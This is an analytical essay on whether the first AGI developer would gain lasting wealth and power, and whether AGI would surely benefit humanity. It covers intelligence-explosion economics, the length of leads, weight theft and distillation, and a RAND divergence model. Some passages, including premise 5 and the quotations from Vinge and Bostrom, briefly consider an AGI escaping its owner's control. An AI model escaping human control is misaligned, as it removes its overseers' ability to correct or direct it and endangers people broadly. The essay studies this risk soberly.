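# Would AGI make its owner rich and powerful, and would it surely benefit humanity?

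## The two claims and the words they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do all or nearly all of the cognitive work people can do. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are among the companies trying to build it, and observers disagree about whether one of them already has. Two claims draw money and political attention to the effort. The ownership claim is that whoever builds AGI first will quickly become richer and more powerful than any rival. The benefit claim is that a system free of human limits will surely benefit humanity.

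People often make both claims at once, though the two are in tension. Competition that makes AI cheap spreads the benefits and reduces the owner's profit.

### What each claim assumes

At its strongest, the ownership claim says that one developer reaches AGI clearly before the others and uses the system to build better systems, so that rivals fall further behind. The developer keeps a large part of the resulting wealth and turns its wealth and technology into political power before anyone can respond. That takes six premises:

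1. Someone arrives clearly first. A near-tie would give nobody the advantage.
2. The lead lasts or grows. The usual reason is an intelligence explosion, a process in which AI speeds up the improvement of AI.
3. The owner keeps much of the value and does not lose it to customers, suppliers, imitators or the tax authorities.
4. Economic and technical superiority converts into political power, at home or over other countries.
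5. The owner commands the system, which means that nobody else takes control of it and that the system does what the owner intends.
6. All this happens quickly, before rivals and governments can adjust.

Becoming rich requires fewer of the premises than becoming powerful. A company with a lead of a year or two and substantial control over its prices could make a fortune without relying on premise 4, or much on premise 6. Domination requires all six, so someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, and treats them as independent, should give the domination claim about a 26 percent chance.

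They are not independent, though, and the link between them depends largely on speed. In a comment on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability would probably give someone a decisive lead, especially if they surprised the rest of the world. If the capacity to do AI research suddenly became the most important resource, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent. He thought this "not too likely", and without rapid change he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

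The benefit claim starts from a diagnosis. Disease, poverty and drudgery persist because human minds are slow, few, forgetful and short-lived, and a system without those limits will remove what people have failed to remove. Its premises are:

7. AI exceeds human limits.
8. Those limits are what holds back human welfare, more than conflict, scarce materials or bad institutions do.
9. The gains reach people generally, including people who own no AI.
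10. The good outcome is certain, not merely likely.

Premise 10 changes the standard of proof for the other three. Someone who puts the chance of a good outcome at 90 percent is an optimist by most standards but still rejects the claim as worded, because "surely" rules out the other 10 percent.

### AGI, superintelligence and owners

Definitions of AGI differ enough to change whether several of these premises are true. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by the economists Korinek and Suh (2024), uses a very demanding definition. Its abstract defines AGI as the ability of AI to perform "all tasks that humans can perform", which would include plumbing and nursing. Its introduction narrows this to all cognitive tasks.

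Their model shows why the word "all" matters. They break human work into small tasks and rank each by its complexity, *i*, which they prefer to interpret as the computation a machine needs to do it. Machines can do any task whose complexity is below an automation index, *I*. People can do these tasks too, so the output of each is *k*(*i*) + *ℓ*(*i*), capital plus labour. At or above the index, only people can do the task, so its output is *ℓ*(*i*) alone. AGI arrives when *I* passes the complexity of the most complex task that any human performs. If human tasks have no upper limit of complexity, AGI never arrives in finite time, however much work machines take over.

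Korinek and Suh also assume that the tasks complement one another, so having plenty of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. Human labour can therefore stay scarce and well paid while some tasks still need people. But in the model wages can also fall before full automation, if machines take over tasks faster than the economy builds up capital. Once no task needs people, wages collapse to what the equivalent machine earns, so an economy where machines can do "nearly all" tasks can be very different from one where they can do "all" of them.

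OpenAI uses a weaker test in its Charter, the statement of principles it adopted in 2018, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" allows for some work that only people can do, and "economically valuable" excludes whatever has no market price. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers instead to systems "generally smarter than humans", which is hard to test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of AI benchmarks, looks at learning instead of performance. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system trained at enormous expense on one occupation after another might pass the Charter's test and fail this one.

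The premises require different levels of capability. OpenAI's definition comes close to what matters for the owner's income, since people pay for economically valuable work. An intelligence explosion might need less than AGI, because a system that did only AI research very well could start one. The benefit claim needs more than AGI, because it requires a system that exceeds people rather than only matching them.

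That further stage is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in virtually every cognitive field. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge distinguished a mind that merely runs faster than a human one from a mind that is better in kind. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and suggested that a thousand years of it might not add up to one human insight. Many promises about AGI rest on its speed and the number of copies, which may not deliver what a better mind would.

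"Owner" is at least as ambiguous as "AGI". The legal owner is normally a company, whose profits belong to its shareholders, but a chief executive or a few engineers with the right access may decide what the system does. A state may also take it over or build its own. Shareholders might therefore collect the money while an insider or a government holds the power. If the system escapes everyone's control, nobody owns it in the sense that premise 5 requires.

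The standard term for the most extreme form of the ownership claim is decisive strategic advantage, which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined it as a lead, in technology and other respects, large enough to let the project or state that holds it achieve "complete world domination". EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. By the same reasoning, an owner of AGI would need to overpower rivals who have nearly-as-good AI, not rivals equipped as they are now. The research institute RAND uses a term with a lower threshold, decisive economic advantage, for a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

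Advocates of an AI race seldom use Bostrom's phrase. In a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes of "robust military superiority" and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner of "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz treats these as equivalent to world domination. That seems unjustified, at least for Amodei's phrase, because a country can be far stronger than its rivals and still be unable to make them obey, as Mateusz himself later argues.

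### Whether AGI has already arrived

Where AI stood in late 2026 depends a good deal on which test one trusts. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Months later, in September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. In ARC Prize's tests, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software, which carries forward only the notes the model selects, and 99.9 percent with software that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. In the second setup, Astra at its highest effort setting needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96 percent of levels.

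OpenAI "declared the AGI era" based on the higher score, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize's staff called Astra a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but said they were not claiming it was AGI. They had warned at the benchmark's launch that even a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI. The benchmark's games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most real work. On OpenAI's launch page, ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt calls Astra the best model the organisation has ever tested, but he claims human parity only "on the benchmark".

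ARC Prize has the stronger argument. The jump from below 1 percent to 62.7 percent within months is remarkable, and anyone who based their scepticism on such puzzles should reconsider. But a set of games cannot show that a system does most economically valuable work, which is OpenAI's own criterion, let alone all cognitive work. A few months before Astra's release, OpenAI described a future in which people set direction, make tradeoffs and apply judgment. That does not read like a description of machines that have taken over nearly all cognitive work, though it may be a view about who should decide rather than who can.

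Anyone who says AGI is here also has something to prove. If Astra is AGI, the claim that AGI makes its owner rich and powerful applies now, and OpenAI should already be pulling away from its competitors.

### Where the claims came from

The earliest versions of these claims were more conditional than many later ones. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, the British statistician I. J. Good (1959) imagined a machine good enough to design a better one, after which nobody would need to work. He thought the result might be a "Utopia" or the "extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) expected medicine to make giant strides every month, and unemployment and overpopulation to follow. He preferred to have the United Nations own and run a single machine,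 because several machines might come into conflict. He supposed that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines would hold a summit and decide to join together. He guessed that all this would happen by 1978.

In 1965, Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever had to make, provided it was "docile enough" to explain how to control it. That condition is an early form of premise 5.

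Vinge quoted the sentence in 1993 but did not believe the condition would hold. He wrote that such a machine would no more be anyone's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also gave one of the clearest early arguments that there would be a race, because each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a ban merely ensures that someone else gets there first. So he expected a race but did not expect the winner to control the machine. He could imagine either a golden age with something close to immortality or human extinction.

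Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) popularized the hopeful version, in which humans merge with their machines instead of losing to them. Bostrom's book returned the discussion to the dangers. He compared humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, and warned that a superintelligence could become extremely powerful and "possibly beyond our control".

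OpenAI's Charter set company policy on both claims without assuming that either was true. The company's stated mission was to "ensure" that AGI benefits all of humanity, which would be unnecessary if the benefit were automatic. The company also promised not to let AGI "unduly concentrate power", a promise worth making only if AGI could do so. It also promised to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start assisting it if that project came close to AGI first, for instance if it had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

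Since then, claims about winning have grown stronger. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects examples from AI companies and their former staff. Anthropic told investors in a pitch deck that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. Amodei has written that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage, and Aschenbrenner has written that a lead of only months could be decisive.

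In its 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to race to AGI. Mateusz reports the journalist Garrison Lovely's objection that the commission cited no evidence that China was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage. Mateusz adds that such recommendations conflate four ideas: that AI could give a superpower a decisive advantage, that it would be good if the United States had it, that the United States can get it soon enough to justify the cost, and that racing remains the best policy once rivals react. Evidence for the first gives little support to the fourth, since an arms race can leave both sides worse off.

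OpenAI's own tone has moved the other way. heise online, in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), found the principles OpenAI published that April more conciliatory and more political than the Charter. In those principles, titled *Our principles* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describes widespread flourishing on a scale that is hard to imagine, but he abandons premise 10 by writing that "this outcome is not guaranteed".

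### Holding one claim without the other

A person can accept the ownership claim without believing that AGI would benefit humanity. Believers in the dominance doctrine, one of several that Amadori and colleagues distinguish, accept almost all of the ownership claim. They hold that the first to build superintelligence gains overwhelming power and keeps the system under control. It does not follow that anyone else gains. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, compare a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, and warn that the technology could make a totalitarian regime unshakable.

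People who expect extinction agree with the dominance camp about the speed and scale of progress but reject premise 5, so they reject both claims. Bostrom was less pessimistic, but his worry about control led him away from racing. According to Goertzel (2015), a critical essay by an AGI developer, Bostrom wanted heavy regulation in *Superintelligence*, and perhaps a small set of government-approved researchers.

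People can also believe that AGI would benefit humanity without believing that it would make its owner dominant. Amadori and colleagues describe a broad group who expect AI to take over much human work and greatly speed up science, but not to give any country weapons that prevail over all others. The optimists among them expect something like a very large industrial revolution, with many sellers and no dominant power.

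Amodei comes closest to combining the two claims, but the owner he has in mind is a coalition of democracies. He wants it to gain the lead and then share the benefits with a widening circle of countries that support it. Altman takes nearly the opposite view. He writes that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or people will hold its power in a decentralised way, and that the second is much better. On that view, the benefit depends partly on the ownership claim being false.

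## How long the first developer would stay ahead

In most industries, a four-month lead makes little difference. The ownership claim depends on AI being an exception. The argument for an exception is that a developer can use its best model to build the next one. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, quote Amodei giving this as the reason a temporary lead could last.

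### How an intelligence explosion would work

Much of AI research is a search for algorithms that get more capability out of the same chips. Researchers propose a change, write the code, run an experiment and decide what to try next. Once AI systems can do most of this work, a company can expand its research by running more copies of them instead of hiring people. The added research leads to better algorithms and so to a more capable model, which does the next round of research faster or better.

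I. J. Good thought that such a loop would "unquestionably" end in an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that it might not, because discoveries get harder to make as the easy ones run out. If nobody added human researchers or chips and only the algorithms improved, the outcome would depend on how much each improvement sped up further discoveries. When algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent, training an equally capable model takes about 1 percent less compute. If discoveries then come more than 1 percent faster, the growth rate rises and progress accelerates. If they come exactly 1 percent faster, progress continues at a constant exponential rate. If they speed up by less than that, growth gradually fades.

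The condition for acceleration is *a* + *b* × *c* > 1, where *a* is the direct effect of past discoveries on the rate of new ones, *b* is the effect of AI capability on that rate, and *c* is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability. Each is the percentage change that follows from a 1 percent change in its cause. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, *a* is well below 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies, including one by Eth and Davidson in 2025, that find *a* is also too small in software to cause acceleration without some other feedback. An explosion therefore depends on *b* × *c*, the part of the loop in which AI does the research.

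### How strong the loop was in 2026

The hardest thing to measure is how much a better model raises research productivity. Cunningham and colleagues measure model capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. They estimate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent.

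Judging by past models, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. That tripling has required roughly three times the research inputs. Unless the seven-point gain then triples the research effort, each round of improvement will be smaller than the one before.

They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported in a survey that Claude makes them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. At that rate, seven points would raise productivity by a factor of about 1.8 instead of 3. If the human staff and the stock of chips stayed fixed, each round of improvement would lead to another just over half as large, and the loop would gradually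 die out.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true return may have been lower still. But the average includes a period when AI hardly helped, so it may understate what the newest models add. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Two of the paper's authors, writing for the research organisation METR (2026), call their calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

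That caution seems right, because the difference between 9 and 15 percent is small compared with the uncertainty in both numbers. The calculation is decent evidence that no explosion was under way in 2026, but it gives little indication of how far off one might be.

Anthropic's publications about its own work point the same way. *When AI builds itself* describes AI as already speeding up the company's work, but says of a model that designs its own successor, "We are not there yet". When the company compared research decisions, Claude models released in 2025 did better than its human researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview, tested in April 2026, did better 64 percent of the time. In September 2026 Anthropic put the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" at 26 percent, but it found no sustained twofold acceleration. Both can be true if experiments and the steps still done by humans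 limit the pace.

Forecasts vary considerably, partly because they concern different events. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that the growth of effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave it 8 percent. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that some AI system could build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028. Clark's prediction could come true without growth in effective compute tripling, since a system might be able to do all the research and still have to wait for chips.

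### Where the loop could stall

Experiments need chips as well as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to the final training of models for release. A thousand times as many AI researchers could plan those experiments better, but they would have to share the same chips.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* models this with a standard economic formula for inputs that can partly replace each other. With equal weights, the pace of software progress is *Y* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where *K* is compute, *L* is the AI labour doing research, and ρ measures how easily labour can stand in for compute. Forethought's example uses ρ = −0.2, which limits the speed-up to about 32 times, however much labour the developer adds. The same formula gives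 very different limits for other values of ρ:

| AI research labour, compute fixed | Speed-up if ρ = 0 | Speed-up if ρ = −0.2 | Speed-up if ρ = −1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times as much | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 times as much | 32 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 times as much | 1,000 | 24 | 2.0 |
| Without limit | no ceiling | 32 | 2 |

The assumptions give similar results for a tenfold increase in labour, but their results differ by a factor of 500 for a millionfold increase. Experience is therefore little help in choosing between them, because nobody has multiplied a research staff by a thousand while holding its chips fixed. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the relationship from changes in the relative prices of researchers and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. Ho and Whitfill (2025) report in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs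 experiments* that experts "disagree wildly" about how much a large supply of AI researchers would accelerate progress. Randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and compute would be a useful experiment, although Cunningham and colleagues note that it would be expensive.

AI may also help with some parts of the work much more than others. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, expect agents to do well where they can test ideas cheaply, such as in improving prompts and the software around a model. They expect agents to struggle more with pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, because testing a change at full scale is so slow and expensive. Suppose two processes each account for half the compute a model needs. If AI eliminated the compute needed for one, overall efficiency would double and then stop improving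 until someone made progress on the other. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and think they are very likely.

They also think progress is more likely in the near term to accelerate in a narrow set of skills than across the board. Programming, mathematics and algorithm tuning give quick, checkable results, unlike much other work. A developer could then be far ahead of its rivals in AI research but offer a product only slightly better than theirs.

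### What a four-month lead would be worth

Suppose developer A automates its AI research four months before developer B, and automation makes research four times as fast. By the time B reaches the point where A automated, A has made further progress that would have taken sixteen months at the old pace. If automation makes research only 1.3 times as fast, A is ahead by a little over five months of ordinary progress, barely more than its original four-month lead.

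After that, B moves as fast as A did. B will take four months to reach A's current level, and by then A will have advanced further. So A's lead in capability has grown from four months of ordinary progress to sixteen, but its lead in calendar time is still four months.

If the loop accelerates, A's lead grows much faster. Suppose A's research runs at four times the old speed in the first month and doubles in speed every month after that. In the four months before B automates, A makes 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 60 months, or five years, of ordinary progress. The same four-month head start could therefore be a commercial inconvenience to B or put it hopelessly behind, depending on how much the loop accelerates.

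If developer B steals developer A's model, or imitates it well enough to automate its own research only one month after A, then A gains four months of ordinary progress during that month at a fourfold speed-up, and a little over one at a speed-up of 1.3. With a four-month lead, a developer with a speed-up of only 1.3 would gain about five months of progress, more than the developer with a fourfold speed-up and a one-month lead. Good security can therefore help the leader more than much faster research.

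All of this assumes that A keeps its automated researchers to itself. If A sells access to them, B can use them too, and both move at four times the old speed from the first day. B then needs only one month to cover the four months of ordinary progress that separated them.

### Many developers or one

The economist Robin Hanson is the best-known defender of the view that AI progress will come from many firms and many modest innovations, without any one project getting far ahead. Kokotajlo (2019) paraphrases a version of the argument that he often heard from people who cited Paul Christiano, in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. In this version, sudden jumps in technology are very rare, and one project is very unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. Trade and theft would spread whatever it did produce, and if it still got slightly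 ahead, others could join forces against it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, tried to show that a single project could dominate even if all progress were gradual. He started from Christiano's prediction of something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that, since the Industrial Revolution, a great power with a thirty-year technological lead could have conquered everyone else. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. At the pace Christiano predicted, a conqueror would need a lead of only four months to three years.

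A project can get such a lead without innovating faster than everybody else combined, because it can use every innovation that others publish and add the ones it keeps secret. Kokotajlo doubted that secrets would leak 10 times faster if research sped up 10 times, since people and institutions would still work at their old speed. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought a whole economy leaks far more than one company does. He put the chance that some project would gain the ability to take over the world at 30 percent or more if progress was gradual.

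In a later post, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he withdrew the argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart get further apart in metres as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. And if 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, most of the acceleration helps its rivals equally. Its lead in ideas then grows slightly, while its lead in time shrinks dramatically. He concluded that holding a three-year lead through a period of tenfold acceleration would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century.

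This correction supports Hanson's side only to the extent that research stays spread out. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. He also quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major power, unlike a company, might get far enough ahead to win a war easily. How long the leader stays ahead therefore depends largely on how much of its progress it makes in-house and keeps secret.

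The size of the lead needed to dominate rivals also matters. Kokotajlo assumed that the required lead shrinks in proportion to the speed of progress. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether any single step in capability would be decisive. If AI improves through a long series of levels, an owner at level 30 might be able to dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29.

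### The record up to mid-2026

In 2019 Kokotajlo supposed that the leading project would be a year ahead of the next, which he thought normal for technology projects. OpenAI's GPT-4 had such a lead. According to Epoch AI, it topped its Capabilities Index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest stay, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026, the top model changed 17 times. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* puts the median stay at about seven weeks.

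The count treats each model separately, so it includes times when a company replaced its own best model, and it probably overstates how often one company overtook another. A short stay at the top can also mean that everyone is releasing models more often. Still, a company that was pulling away from the field would have a long unbroken run at the top, probably with a widening margin, and three months doesn't look like such a run. By the middle of 2026, no company had the uncatchable lead that Anthropic's pitch deck had predicted.

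Developers who publish their models' weights were not far behind either. Epoch AI found that, from January 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The average difference was 8 points on the index, similar to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. If each point makes research 9 percent more productive, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, 8 points would make it about twice as productive. Their estimate rests on self-reports they consider inflated. A developer that was twice as productive for four months would make eight months of ordinary progress in that time. That would make a commercial difference, but it is far less than the five years in the accelerating example.

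None of this proves that leads will stay short. The models in the count mostly helped researchers rather than replacing them, so the record comes from a period when the feedback loop between AI and AI research was weak. Cunningham and colleagues warn that if progress did become self-sustaining, small differences in companies' technical skill could lead to very large differences in effective capability.

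### Catching up by theft and distillation

Followers can also catch up by copying the leader's model, most crudely by stealing its weights, the numbers that training produces and that contain nearly everything the model has learned. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a five-level security scale, on which a company at the top level can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Most observers put AI companies at level 2 or 3. At those levels, a capable state that is determined to steal a model can probably do so, and reaching level 4 or 5 would take more than a few months.

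A developer can also learn from a rival's model without breaking into its systems, through distillation. It puts large numbers of questions to the rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. Some developers have already been accused of doing this through a competitor's ordinary commercial service. The copy may be worse than the original, but the follower avoids part of the expense of finding out what works. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Brundage and Werner's argument that adding more compute and data brings diminishing returns, which makes it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it.

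Theft shortens a lead most when the stolen model is the one doing the research, because the thief also gets the automated researchers. That is how four months could become one in the example. But if the leader's research runs at four times the old speed, a stolen copy is four months of ordinary progress out of date after one month. The thief may also have fewer chips to run it on or less skilled people to improve it. In a real explosion, one theft might not be enough to keep up, and a leader that noticed it would make a second theft harder.

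AI could also make theft harder, by helping companies find and repair their weaknesses before spies exploit them, or easier, by helping the spies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider it unknown whether AI will favour attack or defence, and add that a state that cannot catch up through theft might turn to sabotage.

### Leads that rankings do not show

A public ranking leaves out models that outsiders can't test. It understates the lead only if the leader is holding back more progress than its rivals are. A company may have finished a stronger model months earlier and be using it on its own research, which could make its true lead longer than seven weeks or four months. But its rivals may have unreleased models too. If every developer waits three months before releasing a model, the ranking is out of date but the gaps between developers are about right.

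Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that a company with a narrow lead may do better to keep its best model to itself and use it to build products that competitors cannot match. The article places OpenAI and Anthropic in this position. By its account, a company with a long lead does best by selling access to its model at a high price, while companies that are level with one another compete on the products they build around their models. Altman has rejected the idea of withholding OpenAI's best model, saying of the technology, "I want to put that in everyone's hands". The article's argument is speculative, and it includes no evidence that any company has adopted the strategy.

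If a company did withhold its best model, the effect on its lead could be large. Rivals could no longer use the model for research or train their own models on its answers, so instead of both developers speeding up together, the leader would come closer to speeding up alone. But it would also lose the revenue from selling access. Cunningham and colleagues treat revenue as a feedback loop of its own, because better models bring in money that buys more chips, and more chips make better models. The company would therefore keep more control of its algorithms but be less able to pay for compute, unless its own products or its investors made up the difference. Kokotajlo thought investors would, pointing out in 2019 that DeepMind had never made a profit and was costing its parent company about a billion dollars a year.

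## When a head start becomes lasting economic dominance

A lead in AI research does not automatically make a country richer than its rivals. The best model might stay in a laboratory while another country uses a slightly worse one in every office and factory. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for RAND, Sytsma (2026) models two economic blocs, one with a temporary head start in AI, to see whether the income gap between them closes or keeps widening after the head start ends.

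Sytsma calls a lead that the follower can no longer undo a "decisive economic advantage." It depends more on whether the gap is growing or shrinking than on its size. A leader with five times the follower's income does not have this advantage if the gap is shrinking, but a leader with a slight edge may have it if that edge helps it pull further ahead. Sytsma does not claim that the leader could then make the follower obey. The leader in his model is a country or an alliance, and the model does not specify how much of the income would go to the company that built the AGI.

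### The gaps in the model

Sytsma tracks four differences between the blocs. The technology gap, Δx, is the difference in how much a unit of work produces, whether a person or a machine does it. The deployment gap, Δz, reflects how much AI labour each economy uses. The hardware gap, Δh, is the difference in capacity to run AI, and the capital gap, Δκ, covers other machinery, buildings and equipment per person. All four use a logarithmic scale, on which 0 means parity, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much.

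Together they determine the gap in income per person, Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz), where α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. The first three gaps change over time as follows, with a prime marking the yearly rate of change:

- Δx′ = φ + λxΔx + βΔz
- Δz′ = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ(Δz − Δh)
- Δh′ = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

The term with τ applies only when hardware is scarce, which the model represents as a deployment gap larger than the hardware gap. The leader then cannot run all the AI it wants to, so Δh replaces Δz in the first equation and in the formula for income.

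| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's initial advantages in technology, deployment and hardware, which last 3 to 24 months and then fade | 0 to 1 |
| λx | What the technology gap does by itself: it shrinks if λx is negative and grows if λx is positive | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | The same for the deployment gap | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | The same for the hardware gap | −0.37 to −0.10 |
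| β | How much a deployment gap adds to the technology gap, through learning from use | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much a technology gap adds to the deployment gap, because better AI is useful in more places (unrelated to the ρ in the earlier compute formula) | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much an income gap adds to the hardware gap, through investment | 0.003 to 0.10 |
| τ | How strongly scarce hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

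With a λx of −0.14, for example, copying and catch-up research would halve the technology gap in about five years if nothing else affected it.

If investment responds quickly and capital costs the same in both blocs, the capital gap Δκ rises at once to Δx + Δz, and so does the income gap. If investment is slow, the capital gap follows the income gap at a rate δ, the share of capital that wears out each year, which Sytsma puts at 7 to 12 percent. Slow investment gives the follower more time, but it cannot stop a gap from widening when the other three equations imply that it will.

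### How the gap can widen without an intelligence explosion

Sytsma counts a run as an intelligence explosion if λx is positive, meaning the leader's better AI helps it pull ahead faster than the follower can copy. He also finds that the blocs can diverge even when all three λs are negative and each gap would close in isolation.

Suppose that hardware is plentiful and that the leader holds its deployment gap at 1. Each year, learning from use adds β to the technology gap while copying shrinks it, so the technology gap settles at β divided by the size of λx. That gap then adds ρ times its own size to the deployment gap each year. If this is more than the deployment gap loses by itself, which is the case when β × ρ > λx × λz, each gap makes the other grow.

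If hardware is scarce, the loop depends on investment. A leader with more hardware can run more AI and learn more from it, which improves its technology and raises its income. It then spends part of the extra income on still more hardware. The gap widens if β × μ > λx × (λh + μ). The second μ appears because more hardware raises income, and therefore investment, even before the leader learns anything from using it.

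Sytsma illustrates the model with several invented cases. Three of them have no intelligence explosion, and their numbers give these results:

| Case | Plentiful hardware: β × ρ and λx × λz | Scarce hardware: β × μ and λx × (λh + μ) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 > 0.04 | 0.09 > 0.02 | Diverges in both |
| Stable gap | 0.08 > 0.0225 | 0.01 < 0.015 | Diverges only if hardware is plentiful |
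| Scaling wall | 0.005 < 0.0625 | 0.0005 < 0.06 | Converges in both |

In the development flywheel, λx, λz and λh are all −0.2, so the leader would lose its advantages fairly quickly without the feedback. But β and ρ are both 0.9, and μ is 0.1. With fast investment, the equations imply that the leader's gaps eventually double every year if hardware is plentiful and every four and a half years if it is scarce. The gaps are measured on a logarithmic scale, so one doubling turns a tenfold lead into a hundredfold one.

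In the stable gap, the three λs are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. Only scarce hardware stops the blocs from diverging. They do converge, but the gap takes about 30 years to halve, so it looks permanent over Sytsma's 20-year horizon.

The flywheel depends on very strong assumptions. With β at 0.9, a leader that got twice as much work out of AI would extend its technological lead by nearly 90 percent in a year through experience alone, before any copying. Sytsma's upper limit for μ corresponds to a wartime effort that puts about 10 percent of national income into AI infrastructure every year. His lower limit, 0.3 percent, is close to actual spending in 2025. If hardware was scarce and nothing else in the flywheel changed, about 3.6 percent of national income would have to go into AI infrastructure each year to keep the loop going.

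### What the simulations found

Since nobody knows the true values, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges in the first table. He varied the length of the head start and the speed of investment separately. These are the percentages of runs with each outcome after 20 years, for the shortest and longest head starts:

| Head start | Investment | Gap closing | Gap widening, but less than hundredfold | Hundredfold gap |
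| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6 | 37.6 | 38.8 |
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4 | 33.8 | 45.8 |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2 | 21.4 | 58.4 |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6 | 16.4 | 62.0 |

The blocs converged in about 20 percent of runs, however long the head start was. A longer head start did make a hundredfold gap between them more common.

Sytsma classes the middle group of runs as decisive advantages because their gaps are widening. But after 20 years the leader's income was on average only about 30 percent higher than the follower's, which seems too small a lead to call dominance.

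A hundredfold gap appeared in 2,024 of the 4,000 runs, and 1,942 of those (96 percent) included an intelligence explosion. Another 80 came from reinvestment in scarce hardware, and two came from the loop between deployment and technology. That loop tends to run into hardware limits as deployment grows, and the leader can then pull away only if it reinvests enough.

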